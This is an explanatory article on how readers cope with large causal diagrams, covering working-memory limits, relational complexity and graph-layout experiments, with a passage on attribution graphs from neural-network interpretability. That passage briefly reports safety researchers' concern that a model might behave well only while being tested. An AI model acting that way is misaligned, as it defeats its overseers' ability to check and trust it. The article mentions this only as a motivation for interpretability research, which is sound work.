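# How Large a Causal Diagram Can People Read? Cognitive Load, Graph Readability and Neural Circuit Explanations

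## What is a large causal diagram, and what does reading one involve?

A causal diagram shows the parts of a system as dots or boxes, joined by arrows that each stand for the influence of one part on another. Biologists use such diagrams for the chemistry of cells, and programmers use similar ones for the parts of a large program. Computers can generate them from data, with thousands of parts if the data are rich enough. Since the mid-1990s, researchers in graph drawing, a branch of computer science, have run formal experiments on human readers to learn what makes a drawing hard to read. Psychologists have separately studied the memory and reasoning people use to read such drawings.

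### A diagram with six parts

An imaginary stretch of countryside has six parts: rain, grass, rabbits, foxes, eagles and trapping. Rain makes grass grow, and grass feeds rabbits. Rabbits feed both foxes and eagles. Eagles kill some fox cubs, and trapping kills foxes too. Each of the six parts is a node, and each of the six influences is an edge, or link. Together they make up a graph, and a drawing of it with dots or boxes joined by lines is a node-link diagram.

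Each edge has a direction and a sign. The edge between rain and grass points to grass because, in this example, rain affects grass but grass does not affect rain. Four edges are positive, which means that more of the cause brings more of the effect. The edges from eagles to foxes and from trapping to foxes are negative. An edge may also have a weight, a number for the strength of the influence. A path is a chain of edges from one node to another, and its length is the number of edges in it. Two paths lead from rain to foxes. One goes through grass and rabbits and has length three, and the other also goes through eagles and has length four. An edge from foxes back to rabbits would create a feedback loop, a path that returns to its start.

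Density is the number of edges divided by the number of nodes, so here it is 1. Some researchers prefer to define it as the share of all possible edges that are present. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018) uses that definition in its survey of 152 experiments on graph reading. By that measure the countryside has a density of 20%, because six nodes leave room for 30 arrows. The two measures diverge as graphs grow. A graph with 100 nodes and 200 edges has twice as many edges per node as the countryside, but only about 2% of its possible edges. Edges per node is closer to what a reader sees on the page, since doubling it gives the average number of lines that touch a node.

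Connections are only a small part of the information in a causal diagram. *Visualization Tasks for Unlabelled Graphs* (Oddo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) separates a graph's connections from its labels, and its labels from attributes such as signs and weights. Four nodes can form only 6 different connected graphs if the nodes are unnamed, but 38 if they are named. Direction and sign multiply the possibilities much faster. Each of the six edges in the countryside diagram could point either way and carry either sign, so the same named nodes and connections could belong to 4⁶, or 4,096, different causal diagrams. A reader who remembers only which nodes are connected no longer knows which node affects which, or whether each effect is positive or negative.

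### One graph, many drawings

Changing the layout of a causal diagram can add crossings, which are points where two edges meet without sharing a node, even though the causal relationships stay the same. With rain, grass, rabbits and foxes in a row, eagles above the gap between rabbits and foxes, and trapping at the far right, no edges cross. Spacing the six nodes evenly round a circle in the order rain, rabbits, eagles, grass, foxes, trapping, and drawing the same edges as straight lines, produces three crossings.

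A better layout can remove some crossings, but others are unavoidable. A graph with *n* nodes (three or more, with at most one edge between any two) can be drawn without crossings only if it has no more than 3*n* − 6 edges. For 100 nodes the limit is 294 edges, and many graphs below the limit also have unavoidable crossings. A drawing so crowded that nobody can follow its connections is called a hairball.

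How hard a diagram is to read also depends on what the reader is asked to do. In *An Eye Tracking Study into the Effects of Graph Layout*, Huang (2008) recorded the eye movements of 16 people as they looked at six drawings. Huang found that lines crossing at small angles slowed people down when they had to search for a path, but crossings made little difference when they only had to locate a node. The experiment was small and preliminary, but it shows why calling a diagram "hard to read" doesn't sufficiently describe the problem. The difficulty may come from the graph, the drawing or the task, and it also depends on what the reader already knows.

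Lecture notes from Georgia Tech (2014) list four conditions for a good network drawing, credited to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. Every node is visible, the reader can count each node's links, the reader can follow each link from end to end, and clusters and outliers stand out. These conditions are sensible, but a large causal diagram will often fail them. A diagram that meets all four could still leave its reader unable to predict what changing one part would do.

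### What counts as large

There is no agreed number of nodes at which a diagram becomes large. Yoghourdjian and colleagues reviewed the 152 experiments partly to find one, and three quarters of the experiments used graphs with at most 100 nodes and 200 edges. The sizes clustered at round numbers such as 20, 50 and 100 nodes, so the reviewers suspected that experimenters had chosen them arbitrarily. Most of the experiments with much bigger graphs let people explore interactively and showed only a part at a time. By contrast, a file describing a biological pathway (a chain of interactions within a cell) may hold hundreds or thousands of entities, according to *A taxonomy of visualization tasks for the analysis of biological pathway data* (Murray, McGee and Forbes, 2017). It seems more useful to call a diagram large when readers can no longer use the whole drawing to answer their questions,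 which means the threshold depends on the question.

Neural networks are a recent source of such diagrams. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training, not on rules that a programmer wrote, so people can train one without learning how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying its internal parts. They look for features, which are directions or units inside the network that respond to a recognisable pattern, and for circuits, which are sets of connected features or other components that together carry out a computation. An attribution graph shows the features active on one prompt, with their estimated influence on each other and on the output. It can still have hundreds of nodes after pruning, which removes the nodes and edges that contribute least. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from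 the Inside*, explain that safety researchers want this kind of knowledge because behavioural tests may miss a model that behaves well only while being tested, and evidence about its mechanism might expose it. They treat it as an open question whether such understanding makes models safer. Part of the hope rests on people being able to read a graph and correctly understand what the network did.

### What readers try to do

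Lee, Plaisant and colleagues (2006), in *Task Taxonomy for Graph Visualization*, broke graph reading into small steps. Their examples, many from food webs, show how a task that sounds simple is made up of repeated steps. Finding a node means scanning labels until the right one turns up. A search box can remove that step, so Lee and colleagues suggest that experimenters may want to leave it out of their tests. The psychologist Korner (2011), in *Eye movements reveal distinct search and reasoning processes*, likewise treated searching for nodes as separate from reasoning about how they relate.

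Following a path takes more steps. The reader finds a node, finds its neighbours, picks the right one and repeats the process from there. To trace energy from grass to a rabbit, to a carnivore that eats the rabbit and to another carnivore that eats the first, a reader goes through this cycle three times. To compare routes, the reader also has to remember one path while tracing another. "What is the shortest way from rain to foxes?" and "Which of these two routes matters more?" both require this kind of comparison, though only the second needs weights.

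Predicting the effect of an intervention is a different sort of task. An intervention sets the value of a part from outside, so the reader ignores the arrows that lead into that part and works through those that lead out of it. Suppose somebody releases extra rabbits into the countryside. Rabbits raise the number of foxes directly, with a weight of 0.6. They also raise the number of eagles, with a weight of 0.5, and eagles lower the number of foxes, with a weight of −0.4. If the influences are linear, the reader multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the results:

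0.6 + (0.5 × −0.4) = 0.4

More rabbits therefore mean more foxes. If eagles are fiercer, with a weight of −1.4, the sum becomes 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. The extra rabbits now *reduce* the number of foxes, even though the nodes, arrows and signs are the same.

Biologists face this task at work. Murray and colleagues interviewed seven researchers who use pathway diagrams. In cancer research, for instance, a drug may act on a few genes or gene products, and the researcher wants to know what happens "downstream", further along the arrows. Many of the influences compete, some promoting a process and others inhibiting it. The tasks identified from the interviews also include spotting feedback loops and judging how good the evidence for a link is, which experiments with unlabelled dots and lines do not test.

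Grasping the whole mechanism is the hardest task to define. A person who has grasped it can explain why an outcome occurred, pick out the few influences that mattered and predict the effect of changes that nobody has yet pointed out. Lee and colleagues set aside some high-level tasks that their small steps do not cover, such as finding a meaningful name for a group of nodes. These tasks require interpretation, so an experimenter cannot score the answers as easily as an answer about the length of a path.

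### Working memory and cognitive load

People use working memory to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds, and it has room for only a handful of unfamiliar items. They can hold more by grouping elements into chunks, each of which they store and recall as one unit. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) gives the example of the word "dog", which is three elements for somebody just learning the alphabet and one for a practised reader. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory.

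On their account, the load depends on the number of elements that a person has to process together. The symbols of the chemical elements are hard to learn because there are many, but the load at any moment is low because a learner can take them one at a time. An equation such as 3*x* = 9 has few symbols, but a beginner must relate them all at once to see why *x* is 3. Similarly, finding one label among 300 in a diagram is tedious, but the reader can check each label and forget it. Weighing two opposed routes from rabbits to foxes involves only three edges, but the answer depends on all three together. So the number of nodes is a poor guide to load unless one also knows the task.

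Cognitive load theory divides the load by its source. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself, and extraneous load comes from the way somebody has presented it. In the countryside, the opposed routes are intrinsic, while the crossings in the circular drawing are extraneous and a better layout removes them. Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*, stress that intrinsic load changes only if the material changes or the person learns more. (Older versions of the theory add "germane" load, the effort that goes into learning itself.)

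The division is less clean for graphs than for school algebra. A weak edge with almost no effect on the outcome looks intrinsic because it belongs to the system. But whoever draws the diagram can leave it out, and for most questions that would only help. Pruning an attribution graph relies on this, but it carries a risk that tidying a layout does not, because it changes the graph that people see.

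### How researchers measure readability

Most experimenters ask people questions about a drawing and record their accuracy and response time. Both measures can mislead. Cabouat, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *PREVis* that people's prior beliefs affect their accuracy, and that a task may demand mental arithmetic as well as reading. Prior belief is a particular problem with causal diagrams, because someone who knows that foxes eat rabbits can answer some questions about a diagram of the countryside without reading it.

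Response time can mislead as a measure of how hard a graph is to read, because people who give up quickly record the same short times as people who read quickly. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 22 people to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes in 42 graphs, and let them answer "unsure". In the densest graphs, response time was almost uncorrelated with the number of nodes (−0.04), but the correlation rose to 0.31 when the researchers excluded the "unsure" answers.

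Asking people to rate their effort can reveal differences that performance scores miss. People may answer equally well with two drawings but find one more tiring to use, so Huang, Hong and Eades (2006), in *Predicting Graph Reading Performance*, argued for measuring mental effort alongside performance. Yoghourdjian and colleagues used a nine-step scale from "very very easy" to "very very difficult". The PREVis questionnaire of Cabouat and colleagues has 11 statements and gives separate scores for how well people understand the type of display, how clear they find the layout, and how easily they feel they can read values and patterns. In an online experiment, Cabouat, Ciccione and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Educational Theories of Cognitive Load to Visualization Design and Evaluation*, found that people who rated a visualization as more readable also reported less extraneous load. This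 gives the questionnaires some support, but both ratings are opinions from the same people and don't show that anyone understood more.

Eye trackers record where people look and in what order, so they can show which part of a drawing causes a delay. Physiological signals such as pupil size, heart rate and electrical activity in the brain (recorded by electroencephalography, or EEG) can measure load without relying on opinion, but so far they have not worked well as a simple gauge of difficulty. In the shortest-path experiment, pupil size and heart rate variability had correlations of only 0.09 and 0.12 with task difficulty, and none of the nine EEG sites that the researchers tested had a significant correlation. Pupil size and most of the EEG signals rose as tasks got harder and then fell again. Yoghourdjian and colleagues suspect that they fell because people stopped trying. If they are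 right, a low reading can come from either an easy diagram or one so hard that people give up, and researchers have to check people's answers to know which.

Researchers can also compute properties of a drawing, such as its number of crossings, without testing any readers. This takes little effort and is useful for comparing layouts, but only an experiment with people can show whether a property matters to them.

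All the measures that involve readers depend on what the experimenter asks, and experimenters have mostly asked about structure. In the survey of 152 experiments, 114 included questions about how nodes connect, and the most common task was finding a path. Readers can answer such questions without knowing what the nodes stand for. The shortest path from rabbits to foxes has length one whether eagles are mild or fierce, and a reader who reports it correctly may still be wrong about the effect of releasing rabbits. If people cannot follow the paths in a drawing, they can hardly use it to work out what an intervention would do, so failures in these experiments suggest that causal diagrams of the same size would also be hard to use. Successes are weaker evidence that people can read a causal diagram, because they still have to combine directions, signs and weights after finding the path.

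## How much can a reader hold in mind at once?

The best-known estimate of working memory, about seven items, comes from George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), though Miller himself was wary of it. Psychologists now tend to put the figure nearer four. Neither number directly gives a maximum number of nodes for a diagram, because both come from experiments in which people had to remember things they could no longer see, while someone reading a diagram can look at it again.

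### From seven to about four

In the experiments that Miller reviewed, people heard a list and repeated it back. They could repeat about nine binary digits (ones and zeros) or about five one-syllable words. A word drawn from a list of a thousand carries roughly ten times as much information as a binary digit, so Miller calculated that people would have remembered only two or three words if memory had a fixed capacity for information. He concluded that memory is limited by the number of chunks, regardless of how much information each contains. An experimenter named Sidney Smith trained himself to translate groups of binary digits into single numbers, until he could repeat about 40 binary digits in a row. Miller suspected that the number seven kept turning up in quite different experiments only by coincidence.

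Chunking makes the limit hard to measure. Someone who hears the letters F, B, I, C, B, S, I, B, M, I, R, S may notice four familiar American abbreviations and have only four things to remember instead of twelve. People also rehearse lists silently, which keeps items from fading. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, therefore looked for experiments that prevented both. Some experimenters showed people more items than they had time to rehearse, or kept their attention elsewhere while a list was playing. Others made people repeat one word over and over so they could not rehearse silently. The best materials were familiar, unrelated items, because each is a single chunk and people cannot easily combine them. Under these conditions the estimates fell to between three and five chunks, with an average of about four.

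Chen and Cowan tested the idea with pairs of words that people had learned beforehand. If the limit applies to chunks, a learned pair should take up no more room than a single word. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) summarises the results. In 2005, when people were free to rehearse and had to recall the words in order, a list of four pairs was about as hard as a list of eight single words, which suggests a limit on words. In 2009, when Chen and Cowan prevented rehearsal, people recalled about three units regardless of list length, whether the units were single words or learned pairs, so they could retain about twice as many words in pairs as singly.

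### Is the limit a fixed number?

Other researchers doubt that a single number fits all materials. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people can recall about eight digits and close to six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. *Visual Working Memory Capacity and Proactive Interference* points out that experimenters who use words need careful controls to get the estimate down to four, while those who use pictures need careful controls to get it up to four. A causal diagram contains both words and shapes, so it isn't clear which estimate applies.

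The size of a chunk may matter too. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* reports experiments in which people recalled single words better when the rest of the list included a larger learned chunk. This fits better with chunking as a form of compression than with every chunk filling one slot of a fixed size. If words stored as a group need less space, they leave more for the other words.

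Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan keep the idea of a small central store but make it less rigid. They showed 181 people up to four sets of items, such as three colours followed by three shapes, and asked them to recall all the sets in order. The first set always had three items, so recall of it showed how much the later sets impaired memory. Recall of the first set got worse as the total number of items rose and as the number of sets rose. But for each later item people recalled, they lost only a fraction of an item from the first set. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan think that people quickly form rough, often incomplete chunks, move them into an active part of long-term memory, and keep only a "pointer" to each one in the central store. The effect depended on presenting the sets as clearly separate groups.

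If this is right, a reader might remember considerably more than four nodes from a diagram with obvious groups, though not every node. But these experiments tested only memory, and participants didn't have to work out how one item affected another.

### Problems that people cannot split up

*How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) measured how many variables people can *combine*. The researchers recruited 30 academics used to reading statistical graphs and gave them problems about interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Each problem had a set of bar graphs and an incomplete verbal description, which the participant had to complete to match the graphs. The problems involved two to five variables. The researchers timed the answers and asked people how confident they were.

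Some of the problems were about cakes. Suppose that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that we measure the preference in points on a rating scale. Among plain cakes, the preference for fresh is 1 point for chocolate and 2 points for carrot, so it grows by 1 point from chocolate to carrot. Among iced cakes, it is 1 point for chocolate and 4 for carrot, so it grows by 3. This is a three-way interaction between freshness, flavour and icing:

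(4 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 2

For a four-way interaction, suppose those figures hold only for low-fat cakes, and the same calculation for rich cakes gives 5 instead of 2. Richness now changes how much icing changes how much flavour changes the preference for freshness. Most readers will need to reread that sentence, even though they have just seen the numbers.

Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. The number of bars probably doesn't explain the drop, because the researchers compared each four-way interaction with a pair of three-way interactions that used the same number of bars. On five-way interactions, the academics did no better than chance. They also became less confident as the problems grew. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the experiment, quotes comments such as "I kept losing information".

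People usually handle a big problem by splitting it into smaller ones, but these problems are hard to split. A reader who ignores icing finds that the preference for fresh cakes is 2 points greater on average for carrot than for chocolate, which is true of neither plain nor iced cakes. Leaving out a variable gives the wrong answer, so the reader has to consider all of them together. The particular combinations were also unfamiliar, so nobody had already learned to treat them as chunks.

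Thirty people is a small sample, and the exact limit may depend on the procedure. Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave similar problems to 86 students who knew little about interactions, after worked examples and practice with feedback. Both problems containing a pair of three-way interactions were solved by 63 students. Both four-way problems were solved by 50, and took about a quarter longer. Each problem had four possible answers, so about five students would have got both right by guessing. Four-way interactions were therefore hard but manageable for most of the students, though Du and Sun did not test five-way interactions.

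The graphs and sentences in Du and Sun's experiment stayed on the screen until the student answered, so students did not have to remember the bars. The four-way problems were still harder. Keeping everything in view removes much of the need to remember it, but people still have to combine the information in their heads.

A reader who cannot combine everything may give up, as some people seem to have done in the shortest-path experiment by Yoghourdjian and colleagues. In a University of Queensland statement, *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warned that an overloaded worker may instead switch to a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. Participants' falling confidence in the experiment suggests that they noticed when the task became too hard for them. They might notice less readily if a simpler explanation already seemed plausible.

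### Relational complexity

The theory behind the experiment comes from *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998), which proposed measuring the difficulty of a thought by the number of variables it relates at once. If your choice of restaurant depends only on how much money you have, the relation has two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when you have plenty of money, the relation has three. If hunger also makes you spend more, but only when you aren't really poor, it has four. Halford and colleagues put the limit for adults at about four variables, and called it a soft limit because estimates varied.

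They counted the outcome as one of the variables, so by this measure a reader's limit is three interacting causes. In the 2005 experiment, the limit was four. Five is too many by either count, so the discrepancy makes little difference to the argument here.

On this theory, a task is as complex as its hardest step, however many steps it has. Halford and colleagues also propose testing whether a relation is as complex as it looks by breaking it into smaller relations, recombining them and checking whether anything has changed. Suppose that John played tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. There seem to be three variables (person, game and place), but the game determines the place, so one can recover all the facts from a list of who played what and a list of where each game took place. If Mark also played soccer at the school, however, combining the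 lists wrongly implies that John did too. The place now depends on both person and game, so the three-variable relation cannot be split into these smaller relations without losing information.

Chen, Paas and Sweller base their account of cognitive load on much the same idea, which Sweller calls element interactivity. One of Sweller's examples is a riddle: five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, so what day is tomorrow? The answer is Wednesday. The riddle is hard for its length because you can hardly start on any part of it without considering the rest.

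The two approaches disagree about whether tasks with the same structure must have the same relational complexity, which matters for diagrams. If we number the days from Sunday, the riddle has the same structure as the easy equation *x* + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, so Sweller thought that the two must have the same relational complexity. Halford and colleagues rejected this in their reply to critics, *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*. They argued that people already know how to split an equation into steps, but must grasp the whole riddle before they can work out how to split it. Load therefore depends on the steps a person actually takes, and the same information in a different form may lead to different steps. This seems right to me in theory, and it would mean that nobody can determine the load of a causal diagram from its graph alone.

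### Twenty nodes in a chain, or five arrows into one node

Suppose a causal diagram has twenty nodes in a single chain, and a reader wants to know what happens to the last node when the first one rises. The reader can follow the arrows in order, remembering only whether the current node goes up or down. A positive arrow keeps that direction and a negative arrow reverses it. This takes nineteen steps, but each step relates only three things: the current direction, the sign of the arrow and the new direction.

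Some indirect evidence suggests that people find chains easy in this sense. The website Mempowered describes a study in which people could comfortably follow a long sequence of events, each causing the next, but had far more trouble with nested beliefs, such as what one person wants another to believe about a third. Error rates were 5–10% up to four levels of nesting and nearly 60% at the fifth. Nested beliefs differ from interacting causes, but both require people to keep several relations in mind at once.

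Mistakes still accumulate over a long chain. If a reader gets each link right 98% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all nineteen links right is about 68%. That is a reason to check the work or let a computer highlight the path, but it isn't a limit on working memory.

Suppose a diagram has only six nodes, with five causes all pointing to one effect. The survival of fox cubs, for example, might depend on rain, food, eagles, trapping and disease, with the influence of each depending on the levels of the other four. Even if each cause can only be high or low, there are 32 combinations. A reader could easily look up one combination in a table, but to say in general how eagles affect the cubs, the reader would have to consider the other four causes together, much as in a five-way interaction.

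Five arrows do not always create this problem. If the influences simply add up, the reader can add them to a running total one at a time. If the cubs survive only when all five conditions are favourable, the reader can check each condition in turn and stop at the first failure. The difficulty comes from the rule that combines the causes, which an ordinary causal diagram doesn't show, so the diagram has the same five arrows in all three cases.

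### Why four chunks does not mean four nodes

Someone reading a printed diagram needs to hold in mind only the part they are using, because the diagram stays visible and acts as an external memory. The four-chunk limit on memory therefore does not imply that a diagram should have only four nodes. Cowan excluded experiments in which the items stayed visible during recall, because people could then report what they had in mind and go back for more, just as a reader can look back at a diagram.

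External storage can improve performance. Richmond and colleagues (2024) compared memory tasks that people did in their heads with versions where they could, or had to, store information externally. People with high and low working memory capacity generally performed more alike when external storage was available. Halford and colleagues describe a similar benefit for children putting items in order. If the children hear that A comes before B and B before C, they must combine the two facts mentally. If they can lay out blocks as they go, they place A and B, then add C, and consider only one relation at a time.

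A printed diagram shows the arrows and perhaps the weights, but unlike the blocks, which record the child's progress, it leaves readers to keep their intermediate results in their heads. Suppose a diagram has one input, one output and five layers of three nodes between them, and every node influences every node in the next layer. It has only 17 nodes and 42 edges, but 243 different paths lead from input to output. If the influences are linear, a reader could find the total effect by multiplying the six weights along each path and adding up the 243 results, but that is too much to do mentally. With a pencil, the reader can write a value beside each node of the same diagram and work forward one layer at a time. That takes at most 42 multiplications, and no node has more than three inputs to add up.

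Keeping track of intermediate results can also overload readers when they have fewer than four items to remember. Cowan set aside tasks that require people to store and update items at the same time, such as comparing each item in a stream with the one three places earlier. People find this difficult even though it involves only three items. Readers must do something similar when they weigh the two routes from rabbits to foxes. Depending on the question, they may therefore struggle with four nodes or manage twenty.

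Grouping nodes also reduces the load, and practice can make the groups very large, as it does for chess players who remember whole arrangements of pieces. But a group hides the relations inside it. Halford and colleagues give the example of speed, which is distance divided by time. A driver can treat 60 km/h as one quantity, but has to consider distance and time separately to work out what happens if the distance grows and the time shrinks. Similarly, someone who merges foxes and eagles into "predators" has fewer nodes to keep in mind, but can't use the merged node to work out how eagles affect foxes.

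A diagram also serves as external memory only to the extent that readers can find what they need in it. They can easily look back at a node if its position is obvious and the arrows around it are easy to follow. In a crowded drawing, they may have to search for the node again each time while keeping an intermediate result in mind, and they may forget that result.

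## Which features of a layout make a diagram easier to read?

A diagram is easier to read when it has fewer edge crossings and, to a lesser degree, fewer bends in its edges. Experiments first showed this in the 1990s, but programmers had already been working on that assumption for years when they wrote layout algorithms, which position the nodes and route the edges between them. Besides avoiding crossings and bends, designers have tried to make drawings symmetrical, to leave wide angles between edges that meet at a node, and to align nodes and edges to a grid. Many also minimise "stress", which is low when the distance between two nodes on the page matches the number of steps between them in the graph.

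At first, such rules were based mostly on common sense. Sugiyama (1982), in *Drawing and Understanding Systems Structures*, called crossings the greatest difficulty in tracing a path, and recommended straight lines because they are easy to follow. Sugiyama also noted that the rules conflict. For instance, if the nodes have to stay in rows, removing a crossing may mean bending an edge. An algorithm therefore needs priorities, and we can't tell from common sense whether a crossing is worse than a bend.

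### Testing the rules on readers

Purchase, Cohen and James (1995), in *Validating Graph Drawing Aesthetics*, gave 49 computer science students nine drawings of a graph on paper, and 35 of them returned a week later to read a sparser graph. Students made more errors when drawings had more crossings or more bends. The result for symmetry was inconclusive, because the drawings used to test it had no crossings or bends and most students answered every question correctly.

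Purchase followed this with a larger experiment on a computer screen. In *Which Aesthetic Has the Greatest Effect on Human Understanding?* (1997), 55 students read ten drawings of the same graph, which had 16 nodes and 28 edges. For each of five layout rules, one drawing followed the rule well, another followed it badly, and both followed the other four to a middling degree. In each drawing, students had to find the length of the shortest path between two highlighted nodes, the smallest number of nodes they would have to remove to leave no path between them, and the smallest number of edges they would have to remove to do the same. Because the two nodes were highlighted, students lost no time looking for them.

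The table gives the average number of errors out of three, and the average time for all three questions together.

| Rule | Errors, rule followed | Errors, rule broken | Seconds, rule followed | Seconds, rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few crossings | 0.29 | 0.80 | 66 | 140 |
| Few bends | 0.24 | 0.53 | 67 | 81 |
| Symmetry | 0.29 | 0.31 | 56 | 68 |
| Wide angles at nodes | 0.36 | 0.38 | 77 | 68 |
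| Alignment to a grid | 0.36 | 0.36 | 71 | 77 |

Many line crossings raised students' error rate from 10% to about 27% and doubled the time they took. Bends significantly increased errors, but their effect on time fell just short of significance. Symmetry affected only time. Angles and grid alignment had no significant effect on errors or time.

The result for crossings is convincing, but the ranking of the five rules is less so, because it depends on how much Purchase varied each one. Purchase scored every feature from 0 to 1. The two symmetry drawings scored 0.96 and 0, while the two grid drawings scored 0.46 and 0.21. Even the "good" grid drawing was not very grid-like, and a stronger contrast might have produced an effect. Purchase also cautions against comparing scores between features, which is another reason to be wary of the ranking. Each version of a rule had only one drawing, so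 any oddity in that drawing would look like an effect of the rule, and Purchase admits that some of the drawings were strangely awkward.

Crossings also had a noticeable effect only when there were many of them. Errors did not differ significantly among the five drawings that followed their rules well, though four of them had at least a few crossings. Greatly reducing the number of crossings in a tangled diagram may therefore help readers a good deal, but removing the last one may help very little.

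### Curved edges

All three of Purchase's questions require a reader to follow edges, but wide angles might still help with a different task, such as counting the edges at a node. With straight edges, the positions of the nodes determine the angles, but curved edges can leave a node in any direction where there is room. The artist Mark Lombardi used arcs to draw the networks behind financial and political scandals, and graph-drawing researchers have named a style after him. In a Lombardi drawing, every edge is a circular arc, and the edges at each node are evenly spaced around it.

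*On The Usability of Lombardi Graph Drawings* (Purchase, Hamer and colleagues, 2012) compared straight-line drawings with two approximations of the Lombardi style. One only curved the edges, and the other also moved the nodes. In the study, 69 people each answered 72 questions about graphs with 20 or 40 nodes. They made errors on 14% of questions with straight edges and 20% with either kind of curve, and they were also faster with straight edges. The exception was a question about which of three nodes had the most edges, where errors fell from 14% with straight edges to 8% with the version that moved the nodes. Only curving the edges brought no improvement on this question.

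The participants nevertheless liked one of the curved styles best, the one that left the nodes in place. Their preferences had essentially no correlation with their speed or accuracy, so asking people which layout they like may not identify the one they read best.

In *A User Study on Curved Edges in Graph Visualization*, Xu, Rooney and colleagues (2012) gave all the edges in a drawing the same degree of curvature. They asked 28 people whether a path of length two joined two highlighted nodes, in graphs of 20 to 100 nodes. People took 5.2 seconds on average with straight edges, 6.4 with slight curves and 7.3 with heavy ones. Accuracy was about the same for straight and slightly curved edges (85% and 82%) but fell to 68% for heavy curves, on a task where guessing would give 50%. Heavy curves did not produce significantly more crossings than slight ones, so crossings can't explain why they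 were so much worse. Xu and colleagues suspect that the cause was longer and less smooth paths.

In a second experiment with 65 other people, Xu and colleagues found no significant overall difference between straight edges and Lombardi arcs. This seems to contradict the other study, but two features of the experiment probably explain the difference. Each person saw only one type of edge, which makes small differences harder to detect. A Lombardi algorithm had also chosen the node positions, so the straight edges were drawn in a layout meant for arcs. Fifty of the 65 participants preferred the look of straight edges, so the preference for curves isn't universal. Straight edges seem the safer default for a causal diagram.

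### Stress

Suppose that rain, grass and rabbits form a chain. Rain is one step from grass and two from rabbits, so a low-stress drawing puts rabbits twice as far from rain as grass is. The most popular formula compares the distance on the page with the distance in the graph for every pair of nodes:

stress = sum over all pairs of (distance on page − steps in graph)² ÷ (steps in graph)²

The division stops distant pairs from dominating the total. If the three nodes are in a straight line, one unit apart, the stress is 0. If they form a triangle with sides of one unit, rain and rabbits are one unit apart instead of two, and the stress is (1 − 2)² ÷ 2² = 0.25. However, doubling the size of the straight-line drawing raises its stress from 0 to 3, although its proportions stay the same. Mooney, Miller and colleagues (2025) therefore used a measure that does not depend on size in *Stress in Graph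 Drawings*, and ran three experiments with graphs of 10, 25 and 50 nodes.

The researchers first tested whether people can see stress. Nine experts and 50 novices, half of them trained, judged which drawing in each pair had less stress. Even the untrained novices could do this to some extent, and the size of the graph made no difference. Participants seem to have relied on visible signs such as edge length and node spacing, since only one of the five people interviewed could give a reasonable definition of stress.

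In the second experiment, 75 people chose the drawing they preferred. For each size of graph, the typical participant picked the drawing with less stress more than 80% of the time. The most common reasons they gave were more space between nodes and fewer crossings.

The third experiment tested performance by asking people to give the length of the shortest path between two highlighted nodes, or say that they could not work it out. Average accuracy rose steadily as stress fell, with a correlation of 0.97 across nine levels of stress. Averaging over many answers inflates this figure by removing most of the variation between people and between drawings. The correlation was weaker for 50 nodes (0.80) than for 10 (0.94), and Mooney and colleagues expect stress to make little difference in graphs much larger than 100 nodes.

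Response time was again a poor guide to difficulty. People took longest at middling levels of stress, probably because they gave up quickly when stress was high. At high stress, they were more likely to say that they could not work out the answer.

It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from stress itself. In these drawings, low stress went along with fewer crossings, more even edge lengths and better spacing, any of which might have helped. Mooney and colleagues also note that Yoghourdjian and colleagues had found several measures of crossings to be better predictors of the difficulty of finding a path than a measure related to stress. An algorithm that minimises stress may still be a good choice, since it tends to improve several things at once. But no score guarantees a readable drawing. *Same Quality Metrics, Different Graph Drawings* (2025) shows that drawings with the same scores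 on standard measures of quality can look very different.

### Layered drawing

None of the layouts so far uses the direction of the edges. The usual method for directed graphs does. People call it layered, hierarchical or Sugiyama-style drawing, and it puts the nodes in rows so that most arrows point down the page. Take the countryside from earlier, with an extra arrow from foxes back to rabbits because foxes eat them. The method has six steps:

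1. **Break the loops.** The program pretends that some arrows point the other way until no loops remain. Here it only needs to reverse the arrow from foxes to rabbits.
2. **Assign levels.** Every node goes above the nodes it influences. Rain, grass, rabbits, eagles and foxes take levels one to five. Trapping can go anywhere above foxes, say on level four with eagles.
3. **Split the long edges.** The edge from rabbits to foxes skips level four, so the program adds an invisible "dummy" node there. It does the same for the reversed arrow. Every edge now joins neighbouring levels.
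4. **Order each level.** The program rearranges the nodes within each level to reduce crossings.
5. **Set the horizontal positions.** Without changing the order, the program moves nodes closer to their neighbours and tries to keep long edges straight.
6. **Draw the graph.** The program hides the dummy nodes and restores the reversed arrow, which now points up the page.

The fourth step is the hardest to do well. Once the nodes are in levels, the number of crossings depends only on their order within each level, but five levels of ten nodes have about 6 × 10³² possible arrangements, far too many to try them all. Computers can easily sort a list with just as many possible orders, but minimizing crossings is harder because the best choices for different pairs of nodes can conflict. Putting A to the left of B may save a crossing, and so may putting B to the left of C and C to the left of A, but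 no order does all three. Computer scientists have proved that finding the minimum is "NP-hard", even for two levels when the order of one is fixed. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists suspect that none exists.

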